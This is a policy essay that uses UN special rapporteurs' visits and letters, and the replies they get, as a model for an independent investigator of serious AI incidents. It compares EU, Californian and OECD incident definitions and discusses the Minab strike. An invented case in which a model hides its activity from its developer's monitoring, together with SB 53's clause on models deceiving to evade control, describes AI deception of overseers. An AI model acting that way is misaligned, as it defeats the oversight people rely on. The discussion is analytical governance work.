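# UN special rapporteurs as a model for an independent investigator of serious AI incidents

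## What special rapporteurs do and what counts as a serious AI incident

A United Nations special rapporteur is an unpaid outside expert who examines one human rights problem or one country and reports on it publicly. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints the rapporteurs. There are rapporteurs on torture, the right to education, and the situation in Iran, for example. Other experts do much the same work under the title "independent expert" or in five-member working groups, and the UN calls the whole system its special procedures. None of these experts can compel anyone to produce documents or answer questions, but governments answer some of their letters and fairly often let them visit.

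Some people have called for a UN special rapporteur on artificial intelligence. When an AI system contributes to a death or breaks into a computer network, the company that built it is usually the first to investigate, and may be the only one. An outside expert who can speak publicly but has no legal powers would be comparatively easy to appoint. Whether such a person could find anything out is harder to say, and depends on how the existing post works and what counts as a serious incident.

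### From "no power to act" to sixty mandates

When the UN Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of the Human Rights Council, first met in 1947, its members declared that it had no power to act on complaints about human rights. Limon and Piccone (2014), in *Human Rights Special Procedures*, trace this position to the UN Charter, whose drafters deliberately left out the word "protection", partly because they feared raising hopes that the UN could not meet. For about twenty years the Commission drafted treaties and did not act on complaints.

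From 1965, newly independent states in Africa, Asia and the Middle East pressed the UN to respond to colonialism and apartheid, and in 1966 the Commission grew from 21 members to 32. Former Asian and African colonies held twenty of the 32 seats, a majority, according to Nifosi's *The UN Special Procedures in the field of human rights*. In March 1967 the Commission created its first two mandates. A mandate is the resolution that sets up a post and defines its subject, tasks and term. One established a working group to investigate the torture and ill-treatment of prisoners in South Africa, and the other established a special rapporteur on apartheid. The general legal basis came slightly later, when the Commission's parent body, the Economic and Social Council, adopted resolution 1235. This resolution allowed the Commission to study situations showing "a consistent pattern of violations".

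The sponsors of the first country mandates presented each one as a unique case that would set no precedent. The mandates covered South Africa, then the territories Israel had occupied in 1967, then Chile after the 1973 coup. Nifosi argues that Chile did set a precedent because it involved neither colonialism nor racial discrimination, so the Commission could afterwards look into any country if enough members wanted to. The first thematic mandate came in 1980, when disappearances in Argentina led the Commission to create a working group on enforced disappearances everywhere. That group and the first rapporteurs on executions and torture interpreted their terms of reference boldly and devised their own working methods, which the Commission later endorsed. These experts therefore improvised much of the model that an AI investigator would copy.

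The number of mandates grew quickly after that. Freedman (2016), in *Proliferation of United Nations Special Procedures Mandates*, counts 41 in 2006, when the Council replaced the Commission. The fiftieth followed in March 2014, and Limon and Piccone calculated that at the same rate there would be a hundred by 2030. Growth has since slowed. The UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) reports 60 mandates at the end of 2024, 46 thematic and 14 on single countries, with no increase during the year.

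### Four tools and no powers

The resolutions differ, but the experts use nearly the same tools, according to *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (Nolan, Leibl and colleagues, 2025). On a country visit, which needs the government's invitation, an expert assesses the situation first-hand, states preliminary findings before leaving and publishes a full report later. In a letter, which the UN calls a communication, one or more experts describe an alleged abuse to a government, or sometimes a company, and ask for an explanation or action. Experts also write thematic reports on issues within their mandates and take questions on the reports from states and NGOs at the Council. They use press releases, interviews and other public statements to draw attention to cases they consider urgent.

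In 2024, 87 serving experts, many of whom had other jobs, made 57 visits to 44 states and submitted 181 reports. They also issued 500 press releases and other media items. They sent 665 communications to 124 states and 145 non-state recipients, so they already routinely write to bodies other than governments.

Unlike a court's judgment, a rapporteur's conclusions are not binding. But a rapporteur is not confined to a court's jurisdiction. Under the UN Human Rights Council's *Manual on the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council*, a thematic expert may examine any country, whether or not its government has joined the relevant treaty. The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention comes closest to a court, because it considers information from both sides and issues a legal opinion on whether a detention is arbitrary, though its opinions are not binding either. It issued 71 opinions in 2024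 and learned that year that at least 50 people named in its opinions had been freed, but it is unclear from this count how many would have been released anyway.

A UN commission of inquiry differs from a rapporteur in that the Council sets it up for a particular crisis, usually with several commissioners and a staff of investigators. The Council has mandated both for Syria, but the rapporteur's mandate will start only when the commission's ends. A regulator applies binding rules to an industry and can typically fine a company or order it to change something, whereas a rapporteur can only recommend that a regulator act. According to Nolan and colleagues, the experts rely on expertise, visibility and public pressure in place of enforcement.

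### Three definitions of a serious AI incident

An investigator also needs to know which events to investigate, and here lawmakers have not settled on one answer.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. The European Commission (2025) repeats the definition in draft guidance for companies. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

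- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft's threshold for harm to health is low enough to include temporary impairment of a bodily function and anything that prolongs a hospital stay, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

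California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident" and starts from the kind of event. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Four things count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results
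- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

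In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, published definitions that form a scale from hazard to disaster but have no legal force. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident has led to harm. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and the wording is close enough to the EU's that *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the two directly. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

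An invented case shows how much these differ. A hospital uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to rank emergency patients. The agent misreads a woman's oxygen level and puts her at the bottom of the list, and she dies in the waiting room. A month later, the model's developer discovers that the same model has been disguising part of its activity from the company's monitoring software for weeks.

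| | The patient's death | The disguised activity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Not a serious incident, unless one of the four harms followed |
| California SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| OECD definitions | Serious incident | Hazard, if it could plausibly lead to harm |

Even if the same error had killed sixty patients, it would probably still fall outside the Californian statute, because misreading an oxygen level is not help with a weapon, a violent crime or an escape from control. The statute does not define "loss of control", however, so a lawyer could argue otherwise. The European definition has the opposite gap. It leaves out the disguised activity, which people worried about losing control of AI would most want examined, but it includes breaches of fundamental rights, which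 UN experts are used to dealing with and the Californian list omits.

An investigator would want to examine both parts of the hospital case together, because they might share a cause that nobody would notice otherwise. A useful definition of "serious AI incident" is therefore broad, covering any event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm, or comes close to doing so.

### Who investigates now

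In the hospital case, the company that provides the AI system would be the first to investigate. The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, and the provider itself works out whether its system caused the harm. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report, according to the law firm Freshfields. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year. Much of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the developers' own disclosures.

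This arrangement has some merit, because the developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who understand both, and an outsider would need time to learn what to ask for. But the developer also has a product to sell and perhaps a lawsuit to defend, and it decides first whether something odd is an "incident" at all. In the invented case, the company that found the disguised activity would also judge whether it had "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe. California forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that helps only if somebody finds out that a statement was false. Independence matters because companies may lie, and also because the dead woman's family would otherwise have no way to check the company's answer, even if its staff were scrupulous and got it right.

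### What UN experts have already written about AI

The special procedures have covered AI for some time. The Council's summary for 2024 alone lists reports on AI and new technologies from the experts on privacy, education, racism and the sexual exploitation of children, among others.

Ashwini K.P.'s report on racism, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), for example, argues that AI perpetuates racial discrimination through flawed data, design choices, deliberate misuse and weak accountability. To prepare it, she issued a public call for submissions, and legal clinics and a research centre at Harvard and Stanford helped with the research. Her examples come from policing, education and health care, and she describes them as "illustrative and non-exhaustive". Her claim that the facial recognition systems American police use are more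 likely to wrongly single out people of African descent rests on an article from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. That is reasonable support for a general claim. She also notes that contract and intellectual property law keep outsiders from examining many commercial algorithms, which would immediately hinder an investigator of a single incident.

A year later the working group on business and human rights produced the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). It drew on more than 75 written submissions, along with interviews and consultations. It covers governments and companies that buy and use AI, but does not directly cover development. It also deals mainly with "narrow" systems built for specific tasks. In the invented case, it would help a good deal in assessing the hospital's responsibilities, but much less in assessing those of the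 company that trained the model.

The most recent of the three is by Irene Khan, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* dates her report to 11 June 2026 and summarises it as a warning about the combined influence of governments, digital platforms and AI companies. She presented it to the Council on 17 June, saying that "AI has run amok", according to GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva. Many delegations welcomed the report, but China rejected several findings, including some on Hong Kong's national security law, and India complained of bias. In *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, a press conference recorded by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), Khan said that she was giving "a higher level picture to governments". She wanted them to form coalitions, set up independent regulators and rely less on a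 few large companies.

A thematic report is meant to give a higher-level picture. Its author asks what tends to go wrong and what governments should do about it, and can answer from submissions and published research. One mistaken example seldom undermines the argument. An inquiry into the hospital death would have to establish which version of the model was running, what data it received, whether a nurse saw the ranking and could have overruled it, and whether anyone had reported similar errors before. Seventy-five submissions would not answer these questions if the logs were on the developer's servers.

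The special procedures have long worked on individual cases, and an AI investigator would borrow more from that work than from their thematic reports. Their communications in 2024 concerned 1,265 individuals. That year the working group on disappearances clarified 212 cases, meaning it established what had happened to the person or where they were.

All of this casework developed around states, though. A government has treaty obligations, a diplomatic mission in Geneva that receives the letter, and a reputation among other governments that it may want to protect. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, while businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights, which is a softer term. Khan told reporters that the power of a handful of technology companies now strains a model in which states carry the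 primary obligation. Anyone designing an AI investigator would need to work out which parts of the rapporteurs' method (visits, letters, fact-finding, follow-up and independence) still work when a company holds the evidence.

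## Visits that depend on the host's consent

A country visit is the closest a special rapporteur gets to an inspection. The rapporteur sees the prison or the polluted river in person, and can talk to people whom a letter would never reach. After months of interviews and field visits, Piccone (2010) concluded in *Catalysts for Rights* that visits were the UN experts' most effective tool and that uncooperative governments were the chief obstacle to their work. A government can block a visit by not issuing an invitation.

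### From request to report

Either the expert or the government can propose a visit, but the expert nearly always does so, by writing to the country's diplomatic mission in Geneva. Melzer (2021), in *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*, reported that he asked 57 governments for a visit in his first four years as special rapporteur on torture. In the same period he received one unprompted invitation, from Burkina Faso, which never confirmed it in writing. If a government does not answer, the expert can send reminders and tell the Human Rights Council. When governments agreed to a visit, Melzer waited an average of one year and two months between asking and arriving. For Argentina, he waited two years and eight months.

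Once a government agrees, the two sides settle the timetable and the terms. They negotiate the official meetings, with ministers or judges for example. The expert alone arranges the meetings with victims, lawyers and NGOs, and need not tell the government about them. Under the standard terms of reference, which the UN Human Rights Council has published, the host government guarantees:

- freedom of movement anywhere in the country, including restricted areas
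- access to every prison, detention centre and place of interrogation that the expert considers necessary
- confidential and unsupervised contact with witnesses, including prisoners
- full access to relevant documents
- protection from threats, punishment or court proceedings for anyone who cooperates, before, during and after the visit

The terms do not mention unannounced visits, but torture rapporteurs have insisted on them because a prison governor with a week's warning can repaint the cells and move injured prisoners elsewhere.

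The mission usually lasts one to two weeks. The expert meets the foreign ministry at the start and end, shares preliminary findings with it, and then presents them at a press conference. The expert later sends a draft report to the government, which has at least four weeks, and ideally six, to correct factual errors. The government cannot veto a finding, but the UN publishes the government's comments with the report. Finally, the expert presents the report to the Council, where the state can respond in public.

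### Refusing a bad invitation

In 2002 UN experts began asking to visit the US detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. In October 2005 the US government offered three of them a one-day visit but ruled out private interviews with detainees, and they declined. Prisoners cannot safely describe what guards have done while the guards are listening. If the experts had gone anyway and heard no complaints, their visit would have helped the government more than the prisoners. Manfred Nowak, then the torture rapporteur, visited China that November on terms that included private interviews. If he had made an exception for the United States, other governments would have wanted the same, and the concession might have spread.

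Refusing also had drawbacks. Five experts published a report on the camp in February 2006, using interviews with former detainees, information from lawyers and the US government's answers, and American officials objected that the experts had never been there. No UN expert was let in until February 2023, when Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, spoke to detainees in private. She concluded that their treatment was still cruel, inhuman and degrading. The experts had held out for proper terms and eventually got them, but by then the camp was 21 years old and most of the men held there had left.

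Sometimes the host breaks the terms after the expert has arrived. Seven of the eight visits Melzer made in his first four years went according to the terms. He suspended the other, to Comoros, because he could not get full access to places of detention, according to corrected figures that the UN Human Rights Council issued in April 2021. Those figures still list Comoros as a government that cooperated fully, because it hosted a visit. Counts of visits, including those below, are therefore a poor guide to how much the visitors saw.

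### What a standing invitation is worth

By the end of 2024, 174 states had received a visit from at least one of the experts. Of the 19 that had never received one, 16 had been asked and had not accepted. But according to the UN Human Rights Council, 91 countries received no visit between 2020 and 2024, although experts had asked to visit 80 of them, and 24 accepted none despite having five or more requests pending. The pandemic probably accounts for some of that. Other governments accept some visits but boycott particular mandates or keep experts out of particular regions. Rapporteurs assigned to a single country have the most difficulty gaining entry. Cambodia, Mali and Somalia admitted theirs, for example, while Iran, Israel, Myanmar and North Korea were among eight states that refused.

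In March 2026 the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO, reviewed the UN's database of visit requests. ISHR's *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts* ranks China first, with 21 requests unanswered. Thirteen states had ten or more requests pending or declined over the previous five years, and nine of them sit on the Human Rights Council, which appoints the experts. The torture rapporteur had 40 requests pending worldwide and the working group on disappearances had 38, the two highest totals of any mandate.

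However, a pending request is not always a refusal. Colombia has a long list of pending requests but has hosted nine visits in five years. The experts also could not accept every invitation, because a UN cash shortage has cut them from two visits a year each to one. At that rate, the torture rapporteur would need forty years to make all the visits now pending, even if every government agreed.

Many governments have already agreed, in theory, to accept visits. The UN Human Rights Council's *Facts and figures with regard to the special procedures in 2023* (2024) describes a standing invitation as a state's public declaration that it will "always accept requests for visits" from the thematic experts. The declaration is not binding. At the end of 2024, 128 of the UN's 193 member states had issued one. Melzer's count is a good test of the promise because 30 of the 57 governments he approached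 had standing invitations. He gives the totals and the share with standing invitations, and the right-hand column is the difference between the two.

| How governments answered the torture rapporteur | With a standing invitation (30) | Without one (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Never replied | 14 | 21 |
| Replied, but issued no firm invitation | 5 | 5 |
| Hosted a visit or issued a firm invitation | 11 | 1 |

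A standing invitation is clearly some guide to whether a government will accept a visit. More than a third of the governments that had issued one said yes to Melzer, while the only acceptance from a government without one came from Kosovo, which is not a UN member. But 14 governments that had promised always to accept did not even acknowledge his letter. The difference also doesn't prove that issuing an invitation changed any government's behaviour, since a government that can tolerate scrutiny is more likely both to issue one and to honour it. Comoros and Malaysia issued theirs in early 2019, more than two years into the period he counted, so some states may have received his request before they made the promise. Torture is also an unusually awkward subject for a host, and the expert on education is presumably received more warmly.

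South Africa, India and Kenya all have standing invitations, yet ISHR found between 14 and 17 pending or declined requests for each. In September 2025, 52 countries joined a statement affirming that they would honour the standing invitations they had issued (Norway.no, *Item 5*, 2025). They make up fewer than half of the states that have issued standing invitations.

### Terms for visiting an AI developer

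A visit to an AI developer may need two consents. To inspect a laboratory in San Francisco officially, a special rapporteur would need an invitation from the United States and then the company's permission to enter. UN experts sometimes make official visits to organisations. In 2023, the rapporteur on education visited UNESCO in Paris, and the working group on disappearances visited the African Union, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Both hosts were intergovernmental bodies, so neither visit shows whether a company could invite an expert against its own government's wishes.

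An investigator from outside the UN, perhaps one whom several developers had agreed in advance to admit, could visit with only the company's consent. The state would still control visas and could forbid the company to show anything classified. The investigator would also lack a UN expert's immunity from lawsuits over official findings, which is a drawback when the host company has a large legal department.

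The UN's terms for countries adapt fairly well to a laboratory. A version for developers might run like this:

| What a state guarantees | What a developer would guarantee |
|---|---|
| Movement anywhere, including restricted areas | Entry to any office, and permission to search any internal system relevant to the incident, including systems that contractors run |
| Access to all places of detention | Use of the exact version of the model involved, for tests that the company does not see in advance |
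| Confidential, unsupervised contact with witnesses | Interviews with current and former staff without managers or company lawyers, and a waiver of their confidentiality agreements |
| Private contact with NGOs and the media | Private contact with customers, affected people and outside evaluators |
| Full access to relevant documents | Logs, test results, internal messages, earlier incident reports and contracts with the customer |
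| No reprisals against anyone who cooperates | No dismissal, lawsuit, loss of shares or loss of access to the company's models |
| Security that does not restrict the inquiry | Rules that protect the model's weights and users' private data but do not let the company read the investigator's notes |

The largest gap in this adaptation is that evidence may be lost before the investigator arrives. A prison will still be standing in a year, but a developer may routinely delete its logs after a few weeks. If the investigator of the invented hospital death had to wait fourteen months, as Melzer did on average, the record of the model's inputs and outputs could be gone. The developer might also have replaced the model within days of the death, with good reason if it was endangering patients. Unlike the UN's list, the terms would therefore have to require the company to preserve the model, the logs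 and the relevant messages from the moment it learns of the incident, whether or not it has yet agreed to a visit.

Private interviews would probably cause the most argument. The company might offer its engineers for questioning with a lawyer present and describe this as cooperation. An engineer has much less to fear than a detainee at Guantánamo, but could still lose a salary, shares and perhaps a work visa. The host state controls the visa, which is a reason for it to sign the promise against reprisals too. If the company insisted on the lawyer, the investigator should refuse the visit, as the experts did in 2005, because the resulting report would carry the authority of an independent inquiry without the private interviews most likely to produce candid answers.

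Companies have secrets that deserve protection. Anyone who copies a model's weights has in effect taken the model, and the logs may contain the private conversations of thousands of people. Investigators could read such material on the company's own machines without taking copies. The company would then have four to six weeks to correct errors in the report and to request deletions, with a reason for each. The investigator would decide on these requests, because a company with a veto over the report could use the visit as advertising. The investigator would also publish the number of deletions and the grounds for them.

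Even if the developer agreed to everything the investigator asked for, the investigator would still need the hospital's consent, because the hospital has the patient's records and employs the nurse who may have seen the ranking. A deployed AI system normally involves at least two organisations, the one that built the model and the one that uses it, and each would have to agree.

### The school in Minab

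On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Within a week, a group of UN experts called for an independent investigation. Equipo Nizkor's *UN experts strongly condemn deadly missile strike on girls' school in Iran* (2026) reproduces their statement.

The UN already had a fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Council had created in 2022. The mission, a body much like a commission of inquiry, reported on the strike in September. The activist site YAC News reports in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) that the mission's investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. They counted seven detonation points across the school and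 the naval base next to it. They also found that the school was hit twice, and that the second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. At least 156 people died, most of them children.

The mission identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk and concluded that the school building was its intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News.

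If the missile went where its operators aimed it, any mistake happened earlier, when the school was chosen as a target. AI may have played a part at that stage. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model built by the AI company Anthropic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

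An investigator who wanted to know what the software contributed would need the consent of four hosts. Iran controls the site and access to the survivors. It has had a standing invitation in place for UN experts since 2002, but it refuses to admit the special rapporteur on Iran, and it replied to Melzer without issuing a firm invitation. The US military has the target list, the intelligence behind it and the names of those who approved the strike. The United States issued a standing invitation in 2021 and received at least five visits between 2020 and 2024, but it has since withdrawn from the Council, and the State Department cited the withdrawal when it dismissed the mission's findings.

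By late November, the Pentagon had still not released findings from the US government's internal inquiry into the strike. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

That leaves the two companies. Anthropic might well be the most willing of the four hosts, but a visit there could turn up very little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). If Anthropic honoured every line of the table above, the investigator could read the contract, find out which version of the model the company had supplied, and test whether that version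 tends to treat old information about a building as current. But the analysts' prompts and the model's answers would most likely be on classified military systems that Anthropic cannot see, so the company could cooperate fully and still not know what role Claude had played.

Such a visit would still establish who holds the missing records, and whether the company could have arranged to know more before it supplied the model. A developer could require customers to preserve their records and show them to an investigator with a security clearance, although a defence ministry might refuse to buy on those terms. In the Minab case, investigators learned far more from satellite images, munitions analysis and witnesses than they could have at Anthropic's offices. They still do not know how the school became a target, and the US government can keep that secret for as long as it likes.

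### Cooperation from some, silence from others

The best argument for an AI investigator to accept visits that depend on the host's consent is that willing hosts are useful. Piccone credits country visits with changes including the release of political prisoners, the prosecution of police officers and new laws against domestic violence, and he counts the government's willingness to cooperate among the factors that make such changes likely. Goodwill might matter even more in a laboratory, because an engineer who built the monitoring software can explain in an hour what would take an outsider weeks to reconstruct, and people explain things better to an invited visitor than to someone who has come to seize their files.

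Some of the reforms Piccone cites might have happened without a visit, though, because governments that let experts in are probably more willing to change. His examples also exclude governments that kept experts out, which include many of the worst. Melzer told UN News (2021) that governments had ignored, postponed or declined about 80 per cent of his requests, and that this had kept him away from the places where monitoring was most needed. The queue of 40 requests for the torture mandate strongly supports his account.

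Developers could refuse in the same way, and because so few companies build the most capable models, one refusal would keep an investigator from examining a large part of the field. But a refusal would also be more conspicuous. A government that ignored Melzer's letter was one of 35 that did so, whereas a leading developer that turned away an investigator after a death would have to explain its decision to customers, insurers and legislators, particularly if its competitors had agreed to visits. That pressure might be enough to secure consent in the hospital case, where the company may want to know what went wrong almost as much as the family does, but probably not in a case where the findings could ruin the company.

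Developers could narrow this gap by consenting to visits in advance, as states do for some treaty inspectors, before any of them knows which will have the next serious incident. A promise alone would not be enough, since nearly half of the governments with standing invitations never answered the torture rapporteur. The agreement would also need to set a deadline for answering requests, perhaps ten days, require companies to preserve evidence, and provide for a public notice naming any company that missed the deadline or broke the terms. If a company still refused access, the investigator would have to publish whatever could be learned from outside, as the five experts did on Guantánamo in 2006.

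## Letters of allegation and how often they are answered

Special rapporteurs need an invitation to visit a country but not to write to its government. They can send a letter to any government or company, including those that would never let them visit, and the UN later publishes the letter along with any reply. In 2024 they sent nearly twelve letters for every visit. Governments give some kind of answer to about half of the letters, but only about one letter in 25 leads a government to report that it has properly investigated the allegation or acted on it.

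### From complaint to published letter

Victims can complain to the experts, and so can anyone else, such as an NGO, who acts in good faith and claims direct or reliable knowledge of what happened. Under the experts' code of conduct, which Piccone quotes, complainants must support their claims with clear information, and the experts should not rely exclusively on media reports. The experts can send a letter without first establishing that an allegation is true. In a 2024 letter to Google, for example, they raised their concerns "without prejudging the accuracy of these allegations". The Business and Human Rights Centre, an NGO that tracks how companies behave, has published the letter.

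Complaints go to a single contact point at OHCHR, and each expert decides which ones to pursue. The share they pursue is unknown. Piccone found no consistent system for recording complaints, and four years later Limon and Piccone still could not obtain a total. Human rights defenders also complained that OHCHR did not confirm receipt. By contrast, the UN's treaty committees, which have formal rules about the complaints they accept, could report receiving 9,900 pieces of correspondence in 2009, of which 110 were admissible.

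The experts send an urgent appeal when someone is in immediate danger, such as a prisoner facing execution, and an allegation letter when an alleged abuse has already happened. They also write about laws, policies and practices that they think breach human rights standards. Most letters are signed by several experts (596 of the 665 in 2024).

The experts normally ask for a reply to an allegation letter within 60 days. According to the UN Human Rights Council, the letter then becomes public in an online database, but letters about laws and policies become public after 48 hours. Victims' names appear only if the victims or their families consent, and the UN removes the names of alleged perpetrators.

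The procedure worked well when two rapporteurs wrote to Croatia in December 2008 about a journalist who had received death threats because of his reporting on war crimes. Within three months the government replied that a criminal investigation had traced the threats to a police officer, and that it had suspended him and begun disciplinary proceedings.

### What governments send back

Piccone's study of the replies is large but old. His team examined 8,713 letters that 17 thematic experts sent between 2004 and 2008, and put the response to each into one of five categories.

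| Response | What would count | Share of letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | The government never writes back | 50.7% |
| Immaterial | It acknowledges the letter, or describes its human rights laws in general | 7.8% |
| Unsupported denial | It says that it looked into the matter and found nothing, without describing how | 21.0% |
| Incomplete answer | It accounts for four of the six people named in the letter | 14.8% |
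| Steps taken | It completes an adequate investigation, punishes an offender or helps the victim | 3.5% |

The remaining 2.2 per cent of replies were awaiting translation. The researchers counted letters as they appeared in each expert's records, so a letter signed by three experts could be counted three times. They also had to rely largely on the government's account of an investigation to judge whether it was adequate.

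Governments in Latin America, Eastern Europe and Western Europe (a group that includes the United States and Israel) gave at least an incomplete answer to about a third of the letters they received. The share was 12.6 per cent for Asian governments and 6.9 per cent for African governments. African governments did not reply to 69 per cent of the letters sent to them. Latin American governments did not reply to half, but they seldom issued a bare denial. Democracies were only slightly more likely than other states to reply, but their replies were much more likely to be useful.

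Replies took an average of 124 days. Only about 38 per cent arrived within two months, so at that pace most would now miss the 60-day deadline. Nearly half of the immaterial replies arrived within two months, whereas replies reporting some action most often took between two and six months.

The UN's own figures are more recent but contain less information about the quality of replies. The reply rate was 45.14 per cent in 2019, 48.46 per cent in 2020 and 46.62 per cent in 2024. These rates cover only substantive replies, meaning anything more than an acknowledgement, so a flat denial presumably counts. Before 2019 the UN also counted acknowledgements, so the earlier rates are not comparable.

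How often letters are answered also seems to depend on their subject. The UN's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025) gives totals for each expert since 2006. Recipients had answered 62 per cent of the letters signed by the expert on privacy and 38 per cent of those signed by the expert on torture. The expert on Russia had received one reply to 29 letters.

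A country's response rate can also change abruptly, which the average of around 46 per cent does not show. Between March and May 2024, the experts sent the United States nine letters, and by the end of July it had answered seven. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they sent it ten more, and by the end of April it had answered none. A new administration had taken office in January. ISHR found that the United States and Israel received more letters than any other states in 2025 and gave no substantive reply to any of them. This matters for an AI investigator because many of the leading developers are American, and a rapporteur who made no progress with a company would usually turn to its government.

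### How many letters lead to action

Limon and Piccone updated the earlier study in 2014. Between June 2008 and May 2013 the experts sent 7,901 letters and received 3,988 responses, a rate of 50.5 per cent. Limon and Piccone also scored the quality of replies from 15 states, chosen to represent the UN's regions, to letters sent in the last two of those years. In 8 per cent of these replies, the government reported an adequate investigation or some other real step.

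Multiplying the two gives the share of all letters that ended in reported action:

0.505 × 0.08 ≈ 0.04, or about 4 per cent

The calculation is approximate because it combines data on all recipients over five years with data on 15 states over two. But the result is close to the 3.5 per cent that Piccone found in a larger sample of earlier letters. If the calculated rate still held in 2024, that year's 665 letters would have led to about 27 reports of action.

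This figure may include letters that changed nothing, because a government may report a step that it would have taken anyway. In November 2004 a UN expert sent Bahrain an urgent appeal about two activists, whom the authorities had arrested with a dozen others at a peaceful protest. Three weeks after receiving the letter, the king ordered the release of everyone arrested. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but there had already been protests in Bahrain, and he might have given the same order without the letter.

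The 4 per cent could also be too low. A government that frees a prisoner without writing back is counted as having ignored the letter. And the "steps taken" category includes thorough investigations that found no violation, where there may have been nothing to put right. To measure the effect of the letters, researchers would need to compare these cases with similar ones that the experts had not taken up, which is very hard without a record of rejected complaints.

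An investigator of AI incidents would send a letter first to find something out, so replies that address the allegation are worth counting as well as action. In the 2014 sample, half of the replies addressed the allegation at least in part, so about a quarter of all letters received such a reply. The equivalent figure in the older study was 18 per cent.

However, a government that answers most letters may still provide little information. India answered 67 per cent of the letters it received, but only 8 per cent of its replies dealt with the allegation. Nepal answered just 18 per cent, but all of its replies dealt with the allegation, so an investigator would have learned more from Nepal.

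### Letters to companies

Piccone's sample included 28 letters to bodies other than states. Of these, 57 per cent drew a responsive answer, a higher share than for any region's governments, and none drew an unsupported denial. This is weak evidence that companies respond better than governments, because the sample is small and only four of the ten recipients were companies, among them Coca-Cola and Syngenta. The others included the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, which have more reason than most businesses to stay on good terms with the UN.

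The experts now write to companies far more often than they used to, but companies reply less often than governments do. According to the UN Human Rights Council, the experts sent 76 letters to businesses and other non-state bodies between March and May 2024 and had received 22 replies (29 per cent) by the end of July. Governments answered about half of theirs. The following winter, the experts received seven replies to 26 letters to businesses and other non-state bodies.

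All five Canadian mining companies on the list replied in 2024, perhaps because a mine needs permits, loans and some goodwill from the people living near it. More than thirty of the recipients were in the United States, including banks, fund managers and arms manufacturers. Of these, only Google had sent a substantive reply by the cut-off date, although some had had little more than two months to respond.

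UN experts wrote to X, Meta, Telegram and Google on 18 April 2024, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN experts urge X (formerly Twitter), Meta, Telegram & Google to address* (2024). They raised allegations that the companies' platforms were censoring Palestinian voices and spreading hate speech, and reminded three of the companies that they had not answered earlier letters. In December 2025 the special rapporteur on human rights defenders wrote to X and Meta about how their policies affected activists.

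| Date of letter | Company | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Meta | None |
| December 2022 | Meta | None |
| December 2022 | Google | None |
| March 2023 | Telegram | None |
| April 2024 | Google | By 31 July 2024 |
| April 2024 | Meta | On 29 August 2024 |
| April 2024 | X and Telegram | None by 31 July 2024 |
| December 2025 | X and Meta | None |

In total, the ten letters received two known replies. Sissons (2024) replied for Meta after 133 days, in *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*. This was too late for the UN's table, which lists Meta as not having replied. Some of the companies that the UN counts as ignoring a letter therefore did reply, but late. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' own summaries, *X Corp* and *Meta*, record no reply to the letters of December 2025.

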